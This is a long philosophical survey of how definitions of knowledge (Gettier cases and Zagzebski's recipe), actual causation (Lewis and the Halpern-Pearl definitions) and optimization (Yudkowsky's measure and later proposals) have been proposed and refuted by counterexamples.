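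Zagzebski then adds the good luck by supposing that Smith has just caught virus X, too recently to have caused symptoms or antibodies. Dr. Jones's belief is now true, justified and undefeated in the weaker sense. She still doesn't know that Smith has the virus, because his new infection has nothing to do with her evidence. The example also meets Clark's requirement of true grounds, since she did not infer her diagnosis from anything false.

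### Three ways out

Zagzebski saw three ways to respond. One is to make X guarantee truth, which leaves no false belief for the recipe to start from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection, that people would then know very little. Church, in *The Gettier Problem*, describes the result as a dilemma between Gettier cases and skepticism. *A Cumulative Case Argument* still defends this demanding view, partly on the principle that a person who knows several things, and competently deduces a conclusion from them, knows the conclusion. This principle is hard to combine with fallible knowledge, because many small risks of error can add up to a large one. Zagzebski later proposed a definition, based on intellectual virtue, whose conditions a false belief cannot meet.

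Another response is to tie X so loosely to truth that being right by luck no longer seems objectionable. Perhaps Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel were all justified in believing their metaphysical theories, although most of those theories must be false. If one of the theories happens to be true, some people might say that its author knew it. On this view, nearly all knowledge involves a great deal of luck, and Gettier cases are simply cases of knowledge. Zagzebski doubted that many philosophers would want this view, and it fits everyday knowledge badly, because people who say that Mary usually knows where her husband is do not think she usually gets it right by luck.

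The remaining response is to keep a fallible X and mention luck in the definition. Zagzebski writes this as "true belief + x + luck", which presumably means adding a condition on how luck may contribute to reaching the truth. She thinks we are more forgiving about justification than about knowledge. Justification only requires taking a path that usually leads to the truth, but knowledge requires reaching the truth by that path in the particular case.

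It is hard to say which luck matters. A definition that excludes all luck would again require infallible support, and one that excludes "too much" luck leaves the limit vague. Church, following Duncan Pritchard, sorts luck by kind instead of amount. Suppose Eli sees a car hit a tree on a street where accidents almost never happen. The accident happened by chance, but Eli knows that it happened. Luck in getting the evidence is harmless too, as with the encyclopedia won in a raffle. The harmful kind is luck in whether the belief is true, given how the person formed it. This improves on "no luck", but it relies on the idea of what could easily have happened, so the disputes about safety apply to it too.

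### Whether the falsity must be bad luck

Zagzebski argues for step 3 by supposing that it fails. If some describable feature of the situation made the belief false, a philosopher could add a clause to X that excludes this feature. She concludes that X would then guarantee truth, contrary to step 2. But the amended X might not guarantee truth, because a clause that excludes one source of error can leave others in place.

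But the recipe does not need step 3. It needs only a false belief that meets X, whatever made it false. Suppose a town's official map is very accurate except that it puts every well in the wrong place. A visitor reads the map and believes that there is a well in the main square. The mapmaker's consistent mistake explains why the belief is false, so it is hardly false by chance. Now suppose that somebody dug a well in the square yesterday. The visitor's belief is true and comes from a generally reliable map, but the visitor doesn't know that there is a well there.

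Dropping step 3 also avoids a dispute about whether Gettier cases must involve bad luck cancelled by good luck, as Turri (2011) maintains in *Manifest Failure*. Zagzebski describes the barn façade case this way, with Henry unlucky to be in a district where his eyes are unreliable and lucky to be looking at a real barn. Church thinks this conflates two kinds of luck. In Gettier's own cases, something intervenes between the person's reasons and the truth, whereas nothing comes between Henry and the barn, and only his surroundings are unfavorable. The recipe can avoid this question too, by having Henry look at a façade with a real barn hidden behind it. Even philosophers who think Henry knows in Goldman's version could agree that he doesn't know in this one.

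### Whether good luck can leave X untouched

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Zagzebski assumes that we can always make the false belief true by luck while X still holds. That is plausible if X concerns only the person's evidence, faculties and normal surroundings, but a definition can make X depend on how the belief comes to be true.

Merricks (1997), in *More On Warrant's Entailing Truth*, attributes a definition like this to Sharon Ryan. It says that a belief has warrant if it is justified and either false or non-accidentally true. A justified false belief meets this condition, so the condition is fallible. But if good luck makes the belief true, it is accidentally true and no longer meets the condition, so no Gettier case can satisfy it. Merricks objects that the definition gives warrant to every justified false belief, which seems far too generous.

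Howard-Snyder and colleagues found a less artificial condition. They proposed that a belief has warrant only if it *would not be true by accident if it were true*. Suppose visitors to a zoo see what looks like a zebra but is a mule, which the keeper painted after accidentally poisoning the only zebra last night. Their belief that there is a zebra in front of them is false. But if it had been true, this would most likely have been because the keeper had not poisoned the zebra or had found another one, and the visitors would have seen it in the ordinary way, so the false belief meets the condition. If we apply the recipe by hiding a real zebra behind the mule, the belief becomes true by accident and no longer meets the condition, so the good luck has changed X.

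Taken literally, then, Zagzebski's general claim is false, because some conditions leave a gap between X and truth but still exclude every Gettier case. According to Howard-Snyder and colleagues, she later accepted that their condition does this but objected that it was vague, negative and ad hoc. In *What is Knowledge?*, Zagzebski says that a good definition should avoid such faults and use only concepts less obscure than the one it defines. Howard-Snyder and colleagues reply that they were stating a requirement for any theory of warrant, not trying to define knowledge. This reply is fair, but it limits what they achieved. They call a belief accidentally true when whatever makes it true is not "properly related" to the person's reasons or ways of thinking, and epistemologists had already spent thirty years trying to say what the proper relation is.

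In *Warrant Entails Truth* (1995), Merricks defined warrant as whatever turns true belief into knowledge and argued that a false belief can never have it. Zagzebski had argued that if a condition is fallible, adding it to true belief isn't enough for knowledge. Merricks used almost the same reasoning in the other direction, to argue that if adding a condition to true belief is enough for knowledge, that condition cannot be fallible.

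Suppose, he says, that you have a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort, and you conclude that Jones owns a car. Unknown to you or Jones, an aunt of his has just died and left him a Honda, so your conclusion is true. If it inherited warrant from your belief about the Escort, it would be knowledge, because warrant is by definition what turns true belief into knowledge. But you don't know that Jones owns a car, so your false belief about the Escort cannot have been warranted.

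One can answer that the conclusion did not inherit the premise's warrant. Merricks thinks it must have, because anyone who *knows* that Jones owns an Escort can come to know by this reasoning that he owns a car. Howard-Snyder and colleagues point out that this only covers reasoning from known premises, which are always true, and leaves open whether warrant carries over when the premise is false.

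Merricks also gave an argument that doesn't depend on any inference by the believer. Suppose you hold the same belief about the Escort in a second situation, where the aunt died thousands of miles away a few seconds before you formed it and left Jones an Escort. Your belief is then true by accident, so it lacks warrant. Merricks argued that a distant death you never heard about could not take warrant away, so your false belief in the original situation had none either. In 1997 he strengthened the argument by adding that if a belief has warrant in one situation but not in another, the believer must be better placed in some respect in the first, and being wrong is not an advantage.

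Howard-Snyder and colleagues' reply depends on whether the aunt was there all along. If she had already made her will and was about to die, your false belief was already at risk of coming true by accident, so it did not have warrant to begin with. If there was no such aunt, and nothing else that could have made the belief true by accident, then it would have been true in the ordinary way if it had been true at all. Adding the aunt and her will to the case removes that advantage. Merricks would have to show that every false belief that might have warrant is at risk of coming true by accident. He supports this with examples, but examples can't establish a claim about every case. Howard-Snyder and colleagues claim only that the arguments against warranted false beliefs fail, not that such beliefs are possible.

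*Warrant Does Entail Truth* instead argues that if knowledge consisted of warrant and truth as separate ingredients, every part of knowing something would have to come from one ingredient, from the other, or from simply combining parts of each. But part of knowing something is being right non-accidentally, which is a *relation* between the support for a belief and its truth. The paper argues that no list of separate ingredients can supply this relation unless one of them already guarantees truth. This may be the best explanation of why adding conditions to true belief so often fails, but as a proof it has the same gap as Zagzebski's. The condition that a belief would not be true by accident if it were true does not guarantee truth, yet combining it with truth seems to give exactly non-accidental truth.

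Whether to allow such conditions depends partly on what kind of thing we expect warrant to be. Blome-Tillmann, in *The Folly Of Trying To Define Knowledge*, thinks Merricks's argument is strong if warrant is a natural property and not an "either/or" construction. By a parallel argument, Blome-Tillmann concludes that warrant guarantees belief as well as truth. Anything with warrant would then be knowledge, so there would be no separate ingredient left to find. This last step doesn't follow, because two descriptions can apply to exactly the same cases even though one explains the other, as they would have to in a successful analysis of knowledge.

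### Whether a luckily true belief can be knowledge

Stephen Hetherington rejects step 6. On his view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Knowing Luckily Proposal, Smith was lucky to get a true belief from his evidence and so came close to not knowing, but someone who comes close to not knowing may still know. Smith has knowledge, though it is of poor quality and he could easily have lacked it. Justified true belief would then be sufficient for knowledge. Zagzebski's three options don't include this one, since Hetherington can keep a close tie between justification and truth and still accept the occasional lucky success as knowledge.

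In *The Gettier-illusion*, Hetherington (2012) argues that epistemologists who deny knowledge in Gettier cases are demanding infallibility without noticing it. They say that fallible evidence can give knowledge, but in his view they deny knowledge in these cases because the person could have been wrong.

Mary's case suggests this diagnosis is wrong. Her eyesight is just as fallible on the evenings when her husband is in his chair, and the same epistemologists say she knows then. They deny that she knows when he is across the room because what she saw had nothing to do with his being there. This does not prove them right, and Hetherington can still insist that a disconnected true belief is a poor kind of knowledge. But he then has to explain why it seems so natural to say Mary doesn't know, without assuming that people hold her to a standard they don't apply to her on other evenings.

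Hetherington has since moved closer to the usual view. According to a review of his 2016 book *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now accepts that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge but denies that this refutes the definition. He argues that a belief can't be false in a Gettier case, so the possibility of its being false can't explain why it isn't knowledge. The reviewer replies that the explanation could be that in every Gettier case the belief is false in some nearby situation. On Hetherington's new account, a justified true belief is knowledge if the person's evidence includes every circumstance that would otherwise have made it a Gettier case. The account gives no independent way to identify those circumstances, so it doesn't analyze knowledge in more basic terms.

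### What the recipe rules out

With these corrections, the argument shows something narrower than Zagzebski claimed. Suppose a definition has the form "true belief plus X", and some false belief meets X but could have been true by luck while still meeting X. If beliefs that are true by luck in this way are not knowledge, the definition fails. This applies to definitions in terms of good evidence, generally reliable processes or properly working faculties. Raising the standard for X slightly does not save them, because the argument works equally well with a rarer false belief.

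Zagzebski's argument explains only part of this history, because several of the best-known repairs already guaranteed truth. Goldman's causal definition requires the fact that P to be causally connected with the belief that P, so P must be true. Anyone who believes P when it is false fails Nozick's sensitivity condition. Safety requires the belief to be true in nearby situations, including the actual one. Zagzebski's recipe starts with a false belief that meets the proposed condition, so it cannot produce counterexamples to any of these conditions. Philosophers rejected them because of other counterexamples, such as the barn façades, the red barn and the Halloween party.

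A definition can guarantee truth and still admit Gettier cases. If X is "justified and true", X guarantees truth, but true belief plus X is still just justified true belief, so Gettier's original cases refute it. Church gives a less trivial example. A museum visitor sees what looks like a spring in a box and believes that there is a spring in the box. The visitor is actually seeing an image that mirrors produce from a real spring hidden elsewhere in the same box. The spring causes the belief, so a simple causal condition is met and the belief has to be true, but the visitor doesn't seem to know. Church takes this to show that the causal condition is fallible after all, because the same kind of causal path could have started from a spring under the floorboards. One can equally conclude that guaranteeing truth is not enough, and that the link to truth has to be of the right kind.

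Zagzebski's recipe therefore rules out only one form of definition. A definition can still require that the person be right *because of* their evidence or ability, and it need not consist of true belief plus a separate ingredient. Such a definition may fail for other reasons.

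## Causation as a second series of definitions and counterexamples

Saying that a person is right *because of* their evidence sounds like a claim about causes, and philosophers have no agreed definition of causation either. Over the past fifty years they have proposed and refuted definitions of it much as they did with knowledge. Most of this work concerns *actual causation*, the relation between particular events, such as a dropped match and the fire it started, rather than general claims like "smoking causes lung cancer."

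### Lewis's chains of dependence

In the early 1970s most definitions of causation started from David Hume's idea that events like the effect regularly follow events like the cause. The philosopher David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, objected that such definitions tend to confuse causes with other things, such as preempted causes, which would have produced the effect if something else had not done so first. Lewis had no proof that the definitions were beyond repair, but he thought it was "time to give up and try something else".

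Lewis said that if two distinct events C and E both occurred, E *depends causally* on C if E would not have occurred without C. Lawyers call this the but-for test. To apply it, Lewis takes the possible situations without C that are most like the actual one, and asks whether E occurs in them. A causal chain is a series of actual events in which each event after the first depends causally on the one before. C is a cause of E if and only if a causal chain leads from C to E.

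The definition uses chains because an effect doesn't always depend directly on its cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy was ready to throw if she didn't, but put his rock down when he saw her throw. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. But her rock was in the air only because she threw it, and if it had vanished halfway through its flight, the bottle would have survived, since Billy had already put his rock down. A chain therefore leads from Suzy's throw through the rock's flight to the shattering, and Lewis's definition correctly makes her throw a cause. Philosophers call this *early preemption*, because the backup process stops early.

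One could object that if the rock had not been in the air, it would have been because Suzy never threw it, and then Billy would have thrown. Lewis answers with his account of similarity. He gives great weight to an exact match with the actual world over a long stretch of time, and accepts a small miracle to get it. So a situation in which everything goes as it did until the rock vanishes is closer to the actual one than a situation in which Suzy never throws.

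Chains do not help with *late preemption*. Suppose Billy throws too, just as accurately but a moment later, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered the bottle. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on any stage of the flight, so no chain connects it to Suzy's throw. Lewis's definition then implies that neither throw caused the shattering. The definition is too strong, and the counterexample is quite ordinary, since it needs only two processes racing to produce the same result. A Go player with a backup ready to take over creates a similar difficulty for definitions of optimization.

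A defender could say that without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a different pattern, and that this would have been a different event. Anything that affects the exact time or manner of a shattering, such as a light breeze, would then be among its causes, and Lewis rejected this reply. In 1986 he suggested that Suzy's throw is a cause because the process from it to the shattering is just like one that could have occurred without Billy, in which case the shattering would have depended on the throw.

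### Trumping, influence and transitivity

In *Trumping Preemption* (2000), Jonathan Schaffer described cases that this suggestion could not handle. Suppose it is a law of magic that the first spell anyone casts on a given day takes effect at midnight. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn the prince into a frog, and at six Morgana casts the same spell. At midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer judged that only Merlin's spell caused this. But nothing interrupts Morgana's spell, because spells in this story act without intermediate steps. Considered separately, the two spells are equally well connected to the result.

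In a more familiar example, a major and a sergeant shout "Charge!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. The soldiers seem to charge because of the major's order. This judgment is less secure than the one about Suzy, since the soldiers hear both orders and one might say that both moved them.

Lewis responded with *Causation as Influence* (2000), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls a fairly radical revision, prompted by doubts about preemption. The 1973 definition depends only on whether E would have occurred without C. The new one also depends on when and how E would have occurred if C had been a little different. C *influences* E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C would have led to a range of different versions of E, and C causes E if a chain of influence links them. If the major had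 shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier, the bottle would have shattered slightly earlier, while most small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference to it.

But Billy was only a moment behind. If he had thrown a little sooner, his rock would have arrived first and the bottle would have shattered differently, so his throw also has some influence. Lewis allowed that influence comes in degrees and required that the altered versions not be too distant from the actual event. Someone then has to decide how distant is too distant, much as one has to decide which situations are "nearby" in the safety condition on knowledge.

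Both of Lewis's definitions make causation transitive, so if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. In a well-known counterexample, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and it passes over her head. She would not have ducked without the boulder or survived without ducking, so a causal chain leads from the boulder's fall to her survival. Both definitions therefore imply that the boulder's fall caused her to survive, which seems absurd. Lewis accepted such results. He thought people resist them because they confuse what caused a particular event with what tends to produce events of that kind. He may be right, but he also had a strong reason to want this explanation to be true, because his treatment of early preemption relied on such chains.

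Stephen Yablo proposed in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* that the problems of preemption and transitivity have a single solution. Without the cause, the effect might still have occurred, but only because other things would have gone differently. It would not have occurred "given how things actually went down". The difficulty is saying which actual circumstances to hold fixed.

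### Structural equations and the bottle

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered an exact answer in 2001. They describe a situation by a list of variables and a set of *structural equations*, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. The equations have a direction, so one can calculate whether the bottle shatters from which rocks hit it, but not the reverse. To find what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates the other variables. Once someone has chosen the variables and equations, this calculation takes the place of Lewis's comparisons between possible situations.

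Halpern and Pearl revised their definition in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. In the 2015 version, an event or combination of events X is an actual cause of E if and only if:

1. X and E both happened;
2. there is a set of variables W, possibly empty, such that if we hold W at its actual values and change X, E does not happen;
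3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E, where x′ is some other value for X and w is the actual values of W. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. The third condition excludes causes with unnecessary parts. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not a further cause of it.

For late preemption, Halpern uses variables for whether each child throws, whether each child's rock hits the intact bottle, and whether the bottle shatters. The equations are:

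- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Situation | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw, and we hold "Billy's rock does not hit" fixed | No | Yes | No | No | No |
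| Billy does not throw | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If we remove Suzy's throw and hold nothing else fixed, Billy's rock shatters the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw meets the second condition. It also meets the other two, since she did throw, the bottle did shatter, and a single event has no smaller part that would suffice.

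Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits when we remove his throw, whichever of the other variables we hold fixed (Suzy's throw, her hit and Billy's miss). The algorithm in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) searches such cases automatically, and here it returns only Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit as causes.

The table's third row describes a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, but his rock doesn't hit. Halpern defends using it by pointing to how people argue. If someone asks why Suzy is to blame and Billy isn't, we answer that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. The result also depends on including variables for the hits. Suzy and Billy have the same role in a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle shattered, so no definition based on that model alone could distinguish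 them.

Halpern's definition also gives the expected answer about the hiker. Without the boulder she survives whether or not she ducks, so her survival does not depend on the boulder, whatever we hold fixed. Causation is not transitive on this definition, and it doesn't need to be, because the definition deals with preemption without using chains.

### Why there are three versions

The 2001 version let people suppose that variables other than the cause had values different from their actual ones. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, one could suppose that Billy never threw. Halpern and Pearl needed a further restriction to stop the same move from making Billy's throw a cause. In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where this restriction was too loose. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots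 the prisoner dead. The definition let one suppose that B fired and C did not. The death would then have depended on A's loading the gun, so the definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, even though C's bullet killed the prisoner.

The 2005 version requires the proposed cause to be enough for the effect even with only some of the supposed changes. If C does not shoot and B behaves as he actually did, the loaded gun kills nobody, so A no longer counts as a cause.

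The philosopher Jonathan Livengood pointed out in 2013 that this version still gives strange results about elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the votes for A are causes of A's victory and the votes for B are not. Now suppose there is also a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. If eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, A would have had nine votes, C eight and B two. One of B's two supporters could then have produced a tie by switching to C. Under the 2005 definition, that supporter's vote for B was therefore a cause of A's victory.

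The 2015 version excludes this result because it allows variables to be held only at their actual values. It is also simpler, and Halpern proves that it is stricter, since anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones. Epistemologists never had such a proof about their successive repairs and mostly compared them case by case. But a stricter definition can exclude genuine cases, and this happened here too. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. Each is a cause of the fire under the earlier versions, but only the two together are a cause under the 2015 version.

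Halpern replies that each is still *part* of a cause, and that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under his definition. This works for the forest but not for every case. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Company A is then a cause by itself and company B isn't even part of one, although the law would typically call B a contributing cause. Halpern suggests handling such cases with a separate measure of blame that accounts for what each company knew.

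### Identical equations and different verdicts

Any definition that uses only the equations and the variables' actual values faces another kind of counterexample. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, just as the forest burns if lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. The equations are the same apart from the names of the variables, and in each story both conditions are met. Yet most people think the match helped cause the fire and the antidote did not help cause the survival, since there was no poison for it to neutralize. Such a definition has to count both the match and the antidote as causes, or neither.

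Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causation than structural equations, and added information about what normally happens. In the version he developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a hypothetical situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. The victim's survival depends on the antidote only if we suppose that somebody poisons the coffee, which is not normal, so the antidote is not a cause. The fire depends on the match if we suppose a day without lightning, which is normal, so the match can still count as a cause.

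This repair is ambiguous because "normal" can mean frequent, morally acceptable or working as designed, and these meanings can conflict. Lewis had deliberately excluded such considerations in 1973. People often single out a cause because it is abnormal or because they disapprove of it, but he wanted a "broad and nondiscriminatory concept" that covered all the causes. If he was right, normality explains which causes people mention but does not help define what a cause is.

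Normality also fails to remove some unwanted causes. In a case from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. In a model with variables for whether each track is blocked, the 2005 definition made the flip a cause, because the train's arrival would have depended on it if the left track had been blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock could exclude that supposition as abnormal. But in a version where both tracks are blocked, the train never arrives, and the flip would have prevented it from arriving if the left track had been clear. A clear track is normal, so they can't exclude this supposition, and the flip still counts as a cause of the train's failure to arrive.

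The 2015 definition gets both of these cases right without normality. But if the model instead has variables for whether the train took each track, the definition again counts the flip as a cause. If we hold fixed that the train did not go left and suppose the engineer leaves the switch alone, the train never arrives. Halpern then needs normality to rule out scenarios in which the train doesn't go where the switch sends it.

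### A tiny sample of the possible structures

Clark Glymour and eight co-authors attacked this way of working in *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010). They argued that philosophers were generalizing from their intuitions about a minute fraction of the possible examples, most with only a few variables, and that larger cases produce new puzzles. The standard examples do cover very few of the possibilities. For instance, a rule that turns five yes-or-no votes into one decision has to give an answer for each of 32 patterns of votes, so there are 2³², or more than four billion, such rules.

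In one of their own examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first person disagrees with all four others, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up. Halpern judges that the first two votes both caused this, but in the simplest model his 2015 definition counts only the first as a cause. If the second person had voted for the campfire, the first would have been alone against four and would have won anyway.

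Halpern makes the second vote count as a cause by adding variables for which rule produced the outcome. If we hold fixed that the lone-dissenter rule did not apply and change the second vote, the majority decides for the campfire. The extra variables are reasonable, since the dissenter rule is a backup much like Billy. But he added them after seeing that the simple model gave an answer he rejected. If people can revise either the definition or the model when a case gives the wrong answer, the case is weaker evidence about the definition. Critics of definitions of knowledge make a similar charge of overfitting.

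Glymour and his co-authors accepted that a correct account of actual causation could exist, but they thought the usual method would not find it. This was partly because nobody had shown that philosophers' judgments about such cases are authoritative, and there was little psychological evidence about other people's judgments. A defender of the method can reply that the few structures philosophers discuss, such as a race or a backup, are the ones that matter in courts and accident reports. That may be so, but complicated voting rules are realistic too, and one with only five voters was enough to cause problems.

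### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

New definitions of causation are still appearing. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published seven between 2020 and 2025. They sorted them into three rival types by whether causes make a factual difference, make a counterfactual difference, or fall under regularities. Beckers (2026) proves in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that their seventh definition is equivalent to their fifth, which they had classed under another type. He also rewrites the seventh as a counterfactual definition that agrees with it in every possible model.

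Beckers also shows that Andreas and Günther changed how they distinguish early preemption from Hall's train, two cases that can have the same equations. In the first, Billy throws if and only if Suzy doesn't, and the bottle shatters if either throws. In the second, the train goes left if and only if the engineer doesn't flip the switch, and it arrives by either track. Yet most people judge that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and that the flip did not cause the arrival. Andreas and Günther at first separated the cases by their structure, since a fuller model of preemption includes Billy's readiness to throw. But one can add a similar variable to the train case, and in 2024 they turned to a condition about what is "deviant", which resembles Halpern's normality.

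Beckers tests this condition with a pair of stories. In the first, from Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the second, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee can't. The two stories have the same structure, and each trainee seems to have caused the outcome. But the supervising assassin's readiness to kill violates a moral norm, while the supervising surgeon's readiness to operate does not. Under the later definitions, the trainee assassin therefore caused the victim's death, but the trainee surgeon did not cause the patient's survival. This is a strong objection, because whether the supervisor meant well seems irrelevant to who saved the patient.

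In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers tries to avoid relying on cases by starting from what causal claims are for. He argues that they help people learn and communicate how variables are connected. Since we are rarely certain that a model is complete, he argues, we should also consider simpler models that leave out some of its connections. On his definition, an event is a cause if the effect depends on it in a suitable simplification. In the bottle example, he removes the connection between Billy's rock and the shattering. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise it may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Beckers reports that the verdicts are almost identical to those of his earlier definition. This agreement is mildly encouraging because the two definitions have different starting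 points, but Beckers developed both and already knew the standard cases.

Computer scientists have extended the work to other formal settings. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) offers a definition close to the but-for test for a logic of actions. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) defines actual causes where quantities change continuously, and acknowledges that examples may be the only way to show that such a definition is intuitively sound. Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition. All three Halpern-Pearl versions remain in use, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) presents all of them before generalizing the idea. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a universal definition of actual causation has been "elusive", and some researchers have stopped looking for one.

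### Using the models without an agreed definition

*Counterfactual Spaces* contrasts actual causation with general causation, which every existing mathematical framework defines precisely. Two people who disagree about whether a switch caused a train to arrive can accept the same equations and calculate the same result for every change they might make to the tracks. In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe theories of actual causation as guides for circumstances in which we already know almost everything else. Many disputes about knowledge also arise in such circumstances, as when everyone agrees about what Henry sees and where the barn façades are. But epistemologists have no equally general system of equations that they can use to answer other questions while they argue about the word "know".

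The disputed definitions have still proved useful. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition to fault trees, which engineers draw to show how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses actual causality to explain failures in software-controlled machines, and describes a tool that finds a smallest set of pixels sufficient for an image classifier to reach its original answer. Some of these applications avoid the hard cases by design. The image tool, for example, uses a model in which pixels lead directly to a classification, with no intermediate variable like "Billy's rock hits". Its success is good evidence that the definition is useful, but only weak evidence that it handles preemption correctly.

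Exact definitions also let us prove results that do not depend on anyone's intuitions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) proves that one can restate Halpern's latest definition in the style of Lewis's counterfactuals, without replacing any equations. Halpern considers it an advantage of the 2015 version that causes are easier to compute. Finding the right variables to hold fixed may still take a long search, but once we have them, we can quickly check that they show a single event to be a cause. The earlier versions require a further check over many combinations of variables.

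Halpern wrote that "the literature is littered with attempts to define actual causality and counterexamples to them." He knew no convincing way to show that any definition was right, only that it was useful. In an interview with the forum author Suspended Reason, Livengood recommended Halpern's approach to other philosophers. He said that Halpern studies the traditional puzzles and formalizes a core idea, then fits it to a particular problem domain, even if the result looks odd as an account of ordinary language. The problem provides a standard for right and wrong answers, which intuitions about cases do not.

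*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) is a recent example of such fitting. It adapts the 2015 definition to explain decisions such as the refusal of a loan, and has its users list in advance which variables may count as causes and which they may hold fixed. The lists are a sensible way to keep the search manageable for an applicant who wants to know whether a better credit score would have helped, though they would be arbitrary in a theory of what causation is. People with different purposes may choose different variables and get different causes for the same event. A court that has to reach one verdict must therefore first settle which model to use.

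## Definitions of optimization and agency and the cases against them

The effort to define optimization is much younger than the work on causation and involves far fewer people, many of whom publish on web forums. Their counterexamples include a bottle cap, a liver and a game of Go.

### Hitting a small target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits. We rank all the possible outcomes by how much the process "prefers" them, then work out what fraction are at least as good as the one it reached:

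optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and 4 of them are at least as good as the actual one, the fraction is 1/256 and the optimization power is 8 bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, we replace the fraction with the probability of doing at least this well without optimization.

Any outcome comes first in some ranking. If thirty coin flips give a random-looking string of heads and tails, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore calls something an optimizer only if doing so shortens the whole description of what happens, including the description of what the optimizer wants, and if no explanation without goals is better. A coin that always lands heads hits a small target, but it fails the second condition because "it always lands heads" fully explains its behavior.

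Under this definition, whether something counts as an optimizer depends on who is judging it, as Yudkowsky accepts. A mind powerful enough to predict a person's brain as if it were a machine would not need to think of that person as having goals. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan objects that he can understand every step of a standard optimization algorithm and still regard it as an optimizer. This problem matters to anyone inspecting an AI system, because the definition stops applying once they understand the program.

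It is also hard to say what would have happened without the optimizer. Suppose a friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he expects them to arrive. To measure the friend's optimization, he has to compare arriving with the result of turning at random, which is not what he expects the friend to do. So he must ignore the friend's purpose while keeping all his other beliefs about the city. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures* (2023) suggests that any general procedure for doing this would already need a way to detect agents. Timothy Williamson similarly worried that we may need to know whether someone has knowledge before we can apply the safety condition.

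Yudkowsky's measure also does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities (numbers for how much someone values them) of 0, 3 and 4. One action always gives the middle outcome, so its expected utility, the average weighted by probability, is 3, and it scores about 0.58 bits. Another action gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is 2, but it scores higher, at about 0.79 bits on average.

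*Optimisation Measures* sets six conditions for a better measure of optimization. It should change smoothly, and it should not depend on the units or the zero point of the utility scale. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. A random mixture of two actions should score the average of their scores. The post proves that any measure that meets all six conditions is just expected utility with a particular choice of units and zero point. The conditions are consistent, but we learn little from a measure that meets them. Scott Garrabrant's alternative drops the averaging condition and measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have achieved a result at least as good.

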